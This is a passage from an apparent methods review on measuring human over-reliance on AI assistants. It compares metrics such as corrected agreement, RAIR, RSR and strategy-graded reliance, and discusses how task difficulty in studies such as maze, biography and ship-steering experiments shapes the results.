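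The number of false alarms may matter as well as the rate. Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20 in a session. The simulator studies they use for comparison had eight or fewer, and in some of those, imperfect warnings did help. Participants who encounter months' worth of errors in an hour could learn to ignore an assistant they would have tolerated in daily use. Song and Wolfe add that people in a psychology experiment may distrust any cue they receive, while drivers who choose to switch on a warning system probably trust it.

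### Simulated and real sensory loss

Some assistants are meant for people who are blind or hard of hearing. Sighted people in blindfolds, or hearing people listening through noise, are easier to recruit as test participants, and the experimenter can assign them to a condition at random. They are missing the same information, but they haven't learned to manage without it as people who are blind or hard of hearing have.

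In *The Guide Has Your Back* (Collins, Jung and colleagues, 2023), 16 blind and low-vision people explored virtual parks with a human guide. Most had been blind or had low vision since birth or childhood, and they commonly used a white cane or a guide dog. People with decades of such practice can check a description in ways that don't occur to a sighted person who has just put on a blindfold. The participants' sight also varied too widely for a single blindfold or blur to simulate. Some saw nothing, while others had a full field of view but poor acuity.

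They also wanted different things from a guide. Some hoped for human company and help with social situations, while others wanted more independence. A few preferred an invisible guide so that nobody would know they were using one. A sighted volunteer in a blindfold has no such reasons to accept or refuse help. Collins and colleagues didn't test wrong advice, so their study is evidence about strategies and preferences, not over-reliance.

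MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues came closer to that question in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). They observed six blind or visually impaired people using automatic descriptions of pictures on social media. When a description didn't fit the text of the post, participants tended to trust it and imagine details that would reconcile the two. In an online experiment with 100 more people, participants were more likely to conclude that a description was wrong when its wording emphasized the chance of error.

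Those participants had no picture to look at, so they used the surrounding text as evidence. An experimenter who measured only vision would put their unaided accuracy at chance and miss their use of the text as a check. Descriptions have improved a great deal since 2017, which makes errors rarer and probably harder to notice.

Real dependence also differs from simulated dependence. A blindfolded student who hears the wrong name for a medicine loses a point and can take off the blindfold afterwards, whereas a blind person at home may have to act on the description or find someone to ask. Either of them could rely on the assistant more. Long experience of its mistakes might make the blind person more careful, but the lack of an easy alternative might make them accept more of its advice. The earlier experiments with faulty captions gave hints of such a difference between people with lasting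 hearing loss and people listening through added noise.

Simulated sensory loss is adequate for measuring how much weight people give a cue as their own evidence gets weaker. A claim about how blind or hard-of-hearing people use an assistant requires participants from that group. The experimenter should measure their unaided accuracy with the cane, magnifier or hearing aid they normally use, because that is how they would manage without the assistant. Since these participants are harder to find, it helps to give each person more trials and compare that person's performance with and without the cue.

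### Alternatives to artificial noise

Night, fog and distance make objects harder to see in ways that occur naturally. The drone study showed that the main difficulty with darkness is that a software setting doesn't measure how visible the objects are. With real photographs, the experimenter also needs to know what is in them. A fixed camera can photograph the same parked vehicles at noon and at night, so that the noon picture provides the correct answer for the night one.

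Distance is probably the most useful of the three. A truck photographed from farther away covers fewer pixels, so the experimenter can adjust the difficulty in small steps. Participants understand at once why they can't see it well, and a "move closer" button gives them a natural way to check.

Naturally hard items look realistic because nobody has altered them. But the experimenter can't adjust their difficulty, and sometimes can't establish the correct answer, as with the indistinct forensic recordings. Choosing the hardest items from a small pilot is also misleading. If people get an item right 75% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that no more than three of six pilot participants will. The item will then look much harder in the pilot than it turns out to be in the main study. A second pilot with new people corrects for this.

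Time pressure leaves the picture or sound intact and suits simulated emergencies, such as the target choices in Liu and colleagues' study. It also gives participants a reason to copy the cue, because copying is fast. If they follow more wrong cues under a short deadline, they may have taken in less, or they may have been saving time. The experimenter needs unaided trials with the same deadline to find out how much they could take in.

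Experts doing professional tasks use real skills and habits, and they may care about being right even when the experiment pays them nothing extra. They also expect each answer to be about as common as it is in their work. A radiologist who reads screening scans expects fewer than one in 100 to show cancer. If half the scans in an experiment show cancer, either the radiologist's usual caution is wrong for the task, or the experimenter has to explain the difference and the task becomes less like the professional one. Experts are also hard to recruit, so these studies often have small samples, as Yeh and Wickens's did.

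### When a plain task is better

A plain artificial task is better for studying how something works, such as how the weight people give a cue changes as a picture gets noisier. For such a study, the experimenter needs to know how accurate people are without the cue, include many wrong cues, and keep the cue's errors independent of difficulty. All three are harder in a realistic task, where participants also bring beliefs about fires, robots or fog that the experimenter can't measure.

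A study that aims to predict how often people will be misled in a particular job needs to reproduce the conditions of that job. The stakes, error rates and ways of checking are more important to reproduce than the job's appearance, because they change what a sensible person would do. Plain photographs with rare cue errors and a working "move closer" button would be more informative than a detailed virtual landscape in which every fifth cue is wrong.

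The least useful design adds a dramatic story to a plain task. Telling participants that their noisy pictures come from a rescue drone may change what they believe about the assistant, but nobody's life depends on their answers, and they still can't fly the drone closer to get a better picture. A designer should add a realistic feature only if it could plausibly change people's decisions and the study can still measure unaided accuracy and establish which cues are wrong.

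For researchers who need evidence from both simulated and realistic experiments, Wagner recommends starting with large simulated experiments that cover many factors, then testing the most promising factors in a few realistic ones. For example, researchers using noisy pictures could measure reliance at several noise levels online, then choose two levels to reproduce with real photographs taken at different distances.

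## Measuring over-reliance when difficulty varies

Most measures of over-reliance rise with task difficulty even when people use the assistant as well as they can, so the experimenter needs to know how much of an increase comes from the measure. Suppose participants follow 30% of the assistant's wrong cues on clear pictures and 75% on noisy ones, so that they seem to over-rely far more when the task is hard. Each picture has two possible answers, and the cue is right 80% of the time. Without the assistant, participants get 93% of the clear pictures and 69% of the noisy ones right.

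### Agreement with wrong cues

The simplest measure needs only final answers, so it works in both cue-first and answer-first designs.

Agreement with wrong cues = wrong-cue trials on which the final answer matches the cue / all wrong-cue trials

A participant who ignores the assistant still agrees with a wrong cue whenever they make the same mistake on their own. With two possible answers, every mistake on a wrong-cue trial matches the cue, so chance agreement is 1 minus unaided accuracy. Chance agreement is therefore 7% when unaided accuracy is 93%, and 40% when unaided accuracy is 60%. Even if no participant relied on the assistant, an experimenter who compared these two difficulty levels could report nearly six times as much over-reliance on the harder one.

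Counting "appropriate" decisions has the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* points out that in a two-choice task with fixed advice, participants can be right only by agreeing with correct advice or overriding wrong advice. Their rate of appropriate reliance therefore equals their accuracy, which falls when the task gets harder.

A group that works without the assistant makes a correction possible:

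Corrected agreement = (aided agreement − unaided agreement) / (1 − unaided agreement)

Corrected agreement is the share of answers that the wrong cue changed, divided by the share it could have changed. Both shares are calculated by subtracting unaided agreement, which is how often people without assistance give the answer the wrong cue would have named. *Beyond AI advice* uses this ratio for experiments in which different people worked with and without AI. In the example, corrected agreement is (30 − 7)/(100 − 7), or 25%, on clear pictures and (75 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 64%, on noisy ones.

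The correction assumes that the two groups are equally able and see the same wrong-cue items at the same noise level. It also assumes that nobody moves away from an answer because the assistant suggested it, and that people look just as carefully when they have help. If the assistant makes them careless, the extra mistakes will count as answers that the cue changed. With more than two options, unaided agreement with a wrong cue is not 1 minus accuracy. If unaided participants are right 60% of the time in a 16-category task and spread their mistakes evenly, they will name any given wrong category on fewer than 3% of trials. They will name it more often if it closely resembles the right one.

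*Beyond AI advice* calculates the ratio for each item, sets negative values to zero and then averages, which biases the result upward when few people judge each item. Suppose five people with the assistant and five without it judge each picture, unaided accuracy is 60%, and everyone ignores the cue. The true ratio is zero, but chance differences between the two groups will be positive on some pictures and negative on others. Setting the negative values to zero leaves an average of about 16%. Averaging agreement over all the pictures before calculating the ratio largely avoids this bias.

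Even a perfect correction removes only chance agreement, so the corrected measure still includes cases where a participant sensibly gave up a weak impression for a usually reliable cue. The ideal participant described earlier, who weighs the picture and the cue by probability theory, has a corrected agreement of 9% when unaided accuracy is 93%, and 73% when unaided accuracy is 69%.

### Switching after a different first answer

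An answer-first design makes it possible to observe changes directly. The following measures are common.

- Switch rate: of the trials on which the first answer differed from the cue, the share on which the participant changed to the cue's answer.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the trials with a wrong first answer and a correct cue, the share on which the participant changed to the correct answer.
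- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the trials with a right first answer and a wrong cue, the share on which the participant kept the right answer.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) states the last two definitions for individual trials, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Trials on which the first answer matches the cue don't count toward any of the definitions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can't tell from such trials whether a person relied on the AI or reached the same judgment independently.

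For numerical answers, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the assistant's number. Someone who first estimates 50, sees the assistant's 60 and settles on 58 has moved 80% of the way. The ideal weight rises with difficulty as well, because people should move further when their own estimates are less precise.

Switching and overall agreement can give different results in the same experiment. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted outcomes such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. In the reoffending task, final answers matched the advice 80% of the time with one AI and 85% of the time with a majority of five. RAIR, RSR and the switch rate did not change significantly, so Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that reliance had not increased. Agreement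 may have risen because a majority of five matches people's first answers more often. But the switch rate rose from 33% to 40%, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the experiment can't rule out a real increase in reliance.

### Which first answers enter the count

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is calculated only from trials where the participant's first answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong. Harder tasks leave fewer of these trials, and a larger share of the right first answers are lucky guesses. If the AI gives wrong advice on eight trials, a participant gives about 7.5 right first answers at an unaided accuracy of 93% and about 4.8 at 60%.

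Suppose people either know the answer or guess between two options. At 93% accuracy, they know about 86% of the answers and guess another 7% correctly, so about 7.5% of their right answers are lucky guesses. At 60% accuracy, they know 20% and guess another 40% correctly, so two thirds of their right answers are lucky guesses. Switching from a guess to a cue that is right 80% of the time is reasonable, even when the guess happened to be correct.

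A participant who always keeps an answer they know and always replaces a guess with the cue follows the best available policy in both cases, but their RSR would be about 93% in the first and 33% in the second.

Srinivasan and Thomason measured over-reliance in two tasks as how often people switched to wrong advice after first disagreeing with it. Unaided accuracy was 67% on science questions with two options and 74% for doctors choosing among four diagnoses. If people either know the answer or guess at random, about half of the right answers to the science questions were lucky guesses, compared with about 12% of the right diagnoses, so the same switch rate would be more worrying among the doctors. With four options, a doctor can also switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, which counts as over-reliance under this definition but doesn't lower accuracy. RSR excludes these trials.

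People often have partial evidence about the answer, rather than either knowing it or guessing. The signal detection model allows for this, and gives the following values for an ideal participant who answers first and then sees an 80% reliable cue.

| Unaided accuracy | Ideal RSR | Ideal RAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 91% | 63% |
| 84% | 74% | 72% |
| 75% | 48% | 82% |
| 69% | 27% | 90% |
| 60% | 1% | over 99% |

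Von Felten and colleagues describe 1 as the optimal value of both RAIR and RSR. To reach it on both, a participant would have to know exactly when the AI is wrong, and someone who knew that would hardly need its advice. In their experiment, 46 people diagnosed three diseases. The researchers also sorted these participants by whether each measure was above or below 0.33, the chance level with three options. That is the expected score for someone who picks final answers at random, whereas someone who ignores the AI and keeps every first answer has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0.

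Real participants may not follow the ideal pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), high-ability participants had higher RAIR and higher RSR on complex cases than on simple ones. Greater willingness to follow the AI can't explain both increases, because it would have lowered RSR. However, the increase in RSR could be very small, since the lower bound of its confidence interval is 0.3%.

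RAIR is hard to measure on easy tasks because participants give few wrong first answers. With 32 correct cues and 93% unaided accuracy, a participant gives only about two, and about one participant in nine gives none. RAIR is undefined for those participants, and excluding them distorts the sample because they tend to be the most accurate. Pooling trials across participants, or fitting a statistical model to the individual answers, keeps them in the analysis.

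Confidence ratings on the first answers help with the selection problem. Participants who give up right answers they had rated as guesses are probably using the cue sensibly. Giving up right answers they had rated as certain is much better evidence of over-reliance.

### Accuracy lost to wrong cues

A third approach is to measure how much accuracy wrong cues cost. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* proposes a "stress test" that separates lost performance from reliance. For studies with occasional wrong cues, it uses three quantities, all from wrong-cue trials only:

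- B⁻, the accuracy of first answers
- CP⁻, the accuracy of final answers
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻, the change after the wrong advice

RAIR and RSR then help explain the change. The paper applies this analysis to two existing studies, each with five wrong cues among 24 trials.

| | First answers right (B⁻) | Final answers right (CP⁻) | RSR | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art judgments | 51% | 34% | 67% | 31% |
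| Skin diagnoses by dermatology professionals | 51% | 44% | 85% | 10% |

The professionals lost 7 points to wrong advice, and the art participants lost 17. But the professionals also accepted much less of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, so their smaller loss may reflect a general reluctance to change their minds. In the art study, people who lost less to wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. The paper therefore recommends always reporting performance with correct advice too, because an interface could otherwise look good merely by discouraging people from using the AI.

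First answers also matter when tasks differ in difficulty. In a trip-planning study with three levels of complexity, final accuracy on wrong-cue trials ranged from 21% to 72% across six conditions. Most of this variation was present before people saw the advice, since their first answers varied in nearly the same way. Final accuracy alone would therefore overstate how much complexity made people vulnerable to bad advice. On average, wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, from 47.3% to 45.7%. After adjustment for first answers, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119), though that doesn't establish that complexity has no effect.

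The loss itself still depends on difficulty. If wrong cues never lead anyone to correct a mistake, the loss equals B⁻ × (1 − RSR). A group that keeps two thirds of its right answers loses 31 points if 93% of its first answers were right, but 20 points if 60% were, because it had fewer right answers to lose. An ideal participant with an 80% reliable cue loses 8 points on wrong-cue trials when unaided accuracy is 93% and 50 points when it is 69%. At 69%, that participant still gains 12 points over all trials because correct cues are four times as common as wrong ones.

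A second version of the stress test follows performance over time after an assistant gets worse. It divides accuracy in each later period by accuracy before the change and averages the shortfalls:

Functional resilience = 1 − average of (1 − later accuracy / earlier accuracy), with any shortfall below zero counted as zero

In a chess study, the AI's reliability fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. Participants' final choices were right 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The last two figures are 30% and 47% of the first, which average to a functional resilience of about 0.385. The change had no detectable effect on participants' unaided first choices, so the chess positions probably hadn't become harder. But some loss of accuracy was unavoidable without a warning, because even an ideal participant needs several bad cues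 to detect the drop in reliability.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All the measures so far classify a decision by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and prefers strategy-graded reliance. Under a strategy-graded measure, a person should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, whether or not its advice turns out to be correct.

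They object to outcome grading for two reasons. First, it depends on information that the person doesn't have when deciding. For example, seeing the best doctor in the world would count as a mistake if the treatment failed. Second, it can lead to opposite grades for identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Under outcome grading, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

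Noisy pictures raise the same problem. Suppose a participant whose unaided accuracy is 69% thinks a picture looks slightly more like a truck than a car, by odds of 1.35 to 1. The cue, which is right four times out of five, is "car". Combining the participant's impression with the cue gives about a 25% chance of a truck, so the participant should answer "car". Under outcome grading, that answer counts as over-reliance if the picture shows a truck and as appropriate if it shows a car, even when the impression and the cue are the same in both cases.

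The outcome and strategy measures differ most when the task is hardest. At 60% unaided accuracy, a participant who copies all 40 cues over-relies eight times if judged by outcome, but almost never if judged by strategy. On clear pictures, copying without looking is a poor strategy even on the 32 trials where the cue is correct, because the participant could have done better alone.

To grade a participant's strategy, the experimenter must decide what the participant's expectations should be based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the past record of the person and the AI, the features of the case, and the AI's particular recommendation. If expectations are based only on the past record, the best policy is to follow the AI always or never, depending on who is usually more accurate, so the team can't do better than its better member. An ideal participant also uses the picture,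 so the right decision can change from trial to trial. The experimenter can't see how clear each picture looked to the participant, so individual decisions are hard to grade. Rates over many trials are easier to compare with the ideal.

Fok and Weld also warn that people can rely on an AI well and still perform poorly. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell when the AI is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI, while Blake goes from 50% to 55%. Outcome-graded reliance is nearly perfect for both, so it does not reflect how hard Blake finds the task.

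### How much people switch, and when

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides a way to grade a person's strategy for relying on AI. It defines their reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person over-relies when this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information.

The framework then divides lost performance into two parts. R is the rational decision-maker's score, B is the participant's score, and Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get while switching as often as the participant does. R₀ is the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get alone.

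- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), the cost of switching too often or too rarely
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), the cost of switching on the wrong trials

When unaided accuracy is 84% and the cue is 80% reliable, the ideal participant switches on about 46% of disagreements and scores 89%. Someone who switches equally often but at random has no reliance loss, yet scores only 82%, worse than with no assistance. Another participant switches on 70% of disagreements, which is clearly too many, but still scores 87% because they always switch where their own impression is weakest.

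A reanalysis of an experiment with logic questions found this pattern. Participants followed the AI more often than was rational, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it reduced their performance much more, so telling them to trust the AI less would have helped little.

*Beyond AI advice* makes a related distinction with its detection measures. It calculates d' for advice-taking using only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. The formula is z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Across ten datasets, people accepted about 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice in these cases, which gives a d' of roughly 0.4. But difficulty also affects this measure. For an ideal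 participant with an 80% reliable cue, d' falls from 1.7 when unaided accuracy is 93% to 0.7 when it is 69%.

### Seven ways to combine two judgments

Comparing people with an ideal participant shows how far they fall short, but not what they do instead. Bartlett and McCarley compared people with seven statistical models of how someone might combine their own judgment with an aid's. Each model predicts a person's aided sensitivity from their unaided sensitivity and the aid's own sensitivity. Three of the seven formulas cover the range of strategies.

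- Optimal weighting, the best model: d' = √(d'ₚ² + d'ₐ²), where p is the person and a is the aid. The person averages the strength of both sets of evidence and gives more weight to the better source.
- Best decides, a middling model: d' = the larger of d'ₚ and d'ₐ. The more sensitive of the two makes every decision.
- Coin flip, the poorest model: hit rate = (hit rateₚ + hit rateₐ)/2, with the same average for false alarms, and d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The person settles each disagreement at random.

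In probability matching, as in the coin flip strategy, the person sometimes defers to the aid and otherwise uses their own judgment, but they defer as often as the aid is right. If R is the aid's reliability, the hit rate is R × hit rateₐ + (1 − R) × hit rateₚ, where a is the aid and p is the person working alone. The false alarm rate is calculated the same way.

The third column below shows the models' results for a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, close to the values in the orange-or-blue dot task. The last column gives Bartlett and McCarley's average result over three experiments with the 93% reliable aid.

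| Model | Rule | Predicted aided d' | Prediction minus participants' d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the evidence with equal weights | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Contingent criterion | Shift the cutoff by the ideal amount after each cue | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both say blue | 3.09 | 0.46 |
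| Best decides | Always use the more sensitive source | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defer on 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Defer on half of disagreements | 2.42 | −0.27 |

Participants did better with the aid than without it, but worse than if they had always deferred to whichever was more sensitive, themselves or the aid. Of the models compared, probability matching came closest to their sensitivity. Two of the models apply only to aids that show how strong their evidence is, so when the aid gives just a one-word cue, the contingent criterion model is the fair standard for ideal performance.

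A close match in sensitivity doesn't show that people used probability matching. That rule predicts that answers will lean heavily toward the cue, but participants' answers leaned much less. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted more flexible models, two did about equally well. In one, people shift their cutoff in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person defers on a fixed share of disagreements, and that share varies greatly between people. Bartlett and McCarley consider the first more plausible.

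An experiment with several noise levels could help determine whether people shift a cutoff or defer to the aid at a fixed rate. People who shift a cutoff will overrule the aid mostly on clear pictures, whereas people who defer at a fixed rate will overrule it just as often on pictures they can hardly make out.

The half-sized shift also shows how misleading raw agreement can be. A person with a d' of 2 who shifts that far would reject about 6% of correct cues and follow about 33% of wrong ones, which scoring by outcome would count as over-reliance. But an ideal participant would reject only 1% of correct cues and follow 62% of wrong ones, so this person relies on the aid too little.

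### What to measure and report

In the opening example, every outcome-based measure gets worse on the noisy pictures. Comparison with the ideal reverses the conclusion.

| | Clear pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 93% | 69% |
| Agreement with wrong cues | 30% | 75% |
| Corrected agreement | 25% | 64% |
| Accuracy lost on wrong-cue trials | 23 points | 44 points |
| Ideal agreement with wrong cues | 15% | 81% |
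| Distance from the ideal | 15 points too high | 6 points too low |

Participants over-relied on the AI for the clear pictures and, if anything, slightly under-relied on it for the noisy ones. A study that varies difficulty should therefore report at least the following.

1. Unaided accuracy at each difficulty level, with separate figures for the wrong-cue items if the assistant's errors are real.
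2. Agreement with wrong cues and with correct cues at each level, as raw percentages with the number of trials. Readers can calculate most other measures from these and the unaided accuracy. An answer-first study should add RAIR and RSR with their denominators.
3. The distance from the ideal at each level, for both kinds of cue and for overall accuracy. The experimenter should calculate the ideal for each person where the data allow it, and state how reliable participants believed the cue to be.
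4. Exclusion rules, written down before data collection, along with the results when everyone stays in.

The third item needs a margin of error because ideal agreement is an estimate. With 200 unaided answers and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3 percentage points. An error of that size could shift ideal agreement with wrong cues from 64% to anywhere between 55% and 73%, so an observed rate of 70% would not be evidence of over-reliance.

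Exclusions should depend on performance without the assistant. Bartlett and McCarley removed people whose unaided d' was below 0.5, which suggested that they had misunderstood the task. Including these people did not change the pattern in the first two experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason rejected supposed doctors whose first diagnoses were near chance. A fixed cutoff works less well when difficulty varies. For example, at a noise level where typical unaided accuracy is 60%, a d' cutoff of 0.5 would remove about half of the honest participants. Giving everyone the same very easy trials, with no cue, identifies inattentive people without this bias. Participants should never be excluded for following wrong cues, since that would remove the behavior the study is meant to measure.

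## What experiments found about difficulty and over-reliance

A harder task could make people rely on an assistant either more or less, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives an argument for each. People who find a task hard may rely heavily on the assistant even when they would judge better alone. But the assistant often makes more mistakes on the same hard cases, and people who notice them may lose trust in it and follow it less.

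Participants may rely more on an assistant simply because a task feels hard, but for them to lose trust in it, the assistant must also make more mistakes on hard cases and they must be able to notice them. If the assistant's advice is equally reliable at every difficulty, there are no extra mistakes to notice, so reliance should increase as tasks get harder. If its reliability falls as difficulty rises, the experiment can't separate the increase in reliance from the loss of trust.

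### When the assistant gets worse as well

In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from another one while an aid recommended turning left or right. A problem was hard when both turns would leave about the same distance between the ships. The students followed the aid less on hard problems than on easy ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

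| Difficulty | Number of problems | Recommendations that were wrong | Recommendations that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

The researchers deliberately made the aid err more on hard problems, because a real system probably would. They suggest that students learned about the errors from the score they saw after each problem and lost trust in the aid. However, students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted the aid less on hard problems.

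Part of the drop can be explained without any change in trust, because more of the recommendations on hard problems were wrong. Over the whole experiment, students followed about 75% of correct recommendations and 57% of wrong ones. If those rates had been the same at every difficulty level, students would have followed 75% of the recommendations on easy problems and 68% on hard ones. That difference is about half of the observed drop.

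Following the aid less may also have been sensible, since it was right on only 59% of hard problems. By the formulas for an ideal participant, someone who could choose the correct turn 69% of the time alone should follow about 65% of such recommendations. The students followed 64%, which doesn't by itself show that they trusted the aid too little, though the experiment didn't measure whether their unaided accuracy was close to 69%.

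Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the recommendations. The displayed confidence ranged from about 65% on hard problems to 80% on easy ones, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. Students who trusted the displayed confidence would have underestimated how much the aid's accuracy varied.

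*Guided By AI*, the 2024 study of data exploration, had the same confound but the opposite result. Its 392 participants searched a map for social media posts about illness. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. Participants took up 50% of the AI's batches of suggestions in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, a small but statistically significant difference.

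The study also reports more over-reliance in the hard version, because 2.97% of the suggestions that participants accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.45% in the easy version. But the AI made more irrelevant suggestions in the hard version, which can raise this percentage even if participants behave the same way. For example, suppose someone accepts half of the relevant suggestions and 7% of the irrelevant ones. If 10% of the AI's suggestions are irrelevant, they will make up about 1.5% of those the person accepts. If 20% are irrelevant, they will make up about 3.4%.

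The two tasks also gave people different reasons to use the help. Students who ignored the ship aid only had to choose between two turns, while participants who ignored the map suggestions had to look through 2,000 posts. Participants could check a map suggestion in a moment by pointing at it to see its text. Using more suggestions in the hard version could therefore be a sensible way to search.

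Extra mistakes on hard cases may not reduce people's trust in an assistant much. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid about as much for the tool whether it had made its errors on easy or hard diagrams.

### Harder tasks, more wrong advice accepted

Two earlier experiments kept the assistant's overall reliability fixed and found that people agreed with wrong advice more often as the task got harder. In the first maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 340 people looked for the exits of mazes measuring 10 by 10 (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard) squares. Half did 30 easy and medium mazes with six wrong suggestions, and the others did 15 hard mazes with three.

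People who saw only the AI's suggested exit followed wrong suggestions much more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The difference was 3.97 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 2.53 to 5.48. If that scale is log-odds, as the size of the estimates suggests, someone who followed 1% of wrong suggestions in easy mazes would follow about 35% in medium ones.

Coincidence explains little of this increase. Each maze had four possible exits, so if people working alone got a quarter of the medium mazes wrong and spread their mistakes evenly across the three wrong exits, they would choose the AI's wrong exit about 8% of the time.

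Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied ambiguity instead of size. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose among five professions, such as surgeon and professor, after seeing a suggestion from a simple text classifier. The suggestion was right for 14 of each person's 19 biographies. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without the AI, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (people answer at random). The biographies with wrong suggestions scored from 0.10 to 0.66. The researchers estimated that the odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion rose about 35-fold across that range.

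Coincidence could explain much more of this result. Among people working alone, 8% chose something other than the most popular answer on the easiest of these biographies, and 53% did on the hardest. Some of those answers would have matched the AI's wrong answer by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing biographies on which most of 12 volunteers had disagreed with the AI, but they couldn't remove it. They also compared aided with unaided answers and found that, at every level of difficulty, people were more likely to give the AI's wrong answer when they had seen it. So the AI did mislead people, but the 35-fold rise overstates how much more it misled them on hard biographies.

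### What makes an explanation useful

The maze and biography experiments seem to conflict on when explanations reduce over-reliance. In the maze experiments, some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. Showing some participants which words in a biography had most influenced the AI seemed to help on easy biographies but not on hard ones.

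The evidence from the biographies is weaker. In the main analysis, the effect of explanations changed with difficulty (p = 0.039). But when Zhang, Buchner and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, explanations did not significantly change how much the AI raised agreement in any group (lowest p = 0.141).

Still, the two results are compatible, because the maze explanations made the AI's answer easier to check and the biography explanations did not. Whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, its highlighted route went through a wall. Participants could check for this without solving the maze, which saved the most work when the maze was large. The highlighted words in a biography show what influenced the classifier, but seeing "patients" in color doesn't help a reader tell whether the person is a surgeon or a physician.

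Further maze experiments support this account. In both medium and hard mazes, people followed more wrong suggestions when the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route. In another version, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it followed no wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people rarely go along with an AI when they know it is wrong. But each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could still be several percent.

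### Hard tasks and neglected advice

The maze, biography and data-exploration studies, all from 2023 and 2024, measured how often people accepted bad advice. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds evidence about people failing to use good advice. Much of it comes from Jason McCarley's group, which had earlier compared seven models and found that people used a reliable aid too little.

*Leaving money on the table*, which appeared online in November 2025, found that people fell furthest short of the ideal when the task was hardest or the aid most reliable. Difficulty and reliability varied between participants, and everyone did the task both with and without the aid. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when it gets better or the task gets harder, and that the resulting loss of accuracy is substantial.

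People can use the aid slightly more on hard tasks than on easy ones and still fall further short of the ideal level of reliance, because that level rises steeply with difficulty. Greater under-reliance on hard tasks therefore doesn't mean that people used the aid less on them.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier pair of experiments from the same group on how people go wrong. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups of participants, which made the task easier for some than for others. The researchers compared the two explanations that the dot experiments left open, that people shift their cutoff too little or that they defer to the aid on some trials. A model in which people choose at random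 between these strategies on each trial fitted best.

*Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022) found that task difficulty had no significant overall effect on how closely people's final answers matched the AI's, which appears to contradict the idea that people rely more on an assistant when a task is hard. Participants saw a structure of 15 colored blocks and filled in a grid to show how it would look from above or below. In practice trials without the AI, they filled in 99% of the squares correctly for the view from above and 49% for the view from below. Among the ten people whose AI was right on 97.5% of squares, the match was lower for the harder view from below, at 83% compared with 96% for the view from above.

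But people who can do the easy view alone will match an accurate AI without looking at its answer. On the hard view, the same people would have matched only about half of the AI's squares without help. Their final answers matched 83%, so the AI probably changed many of them. Cao and Huang also found that people spent more of their time looking at the AI's answer on the hard view. They probably relied on the AI more when the task was hard, but not enough, since copying its answer would have given them nearly perfect grids.

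### Two experiments that found both mistakes

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants answered first, then saw an assistant's suggestion and could change their answers. Different versions of the assistant were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. Twenty people worked in each condition, with either a normal or a hard set of 30 pairs.

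| Pairs and assistant | First answers right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
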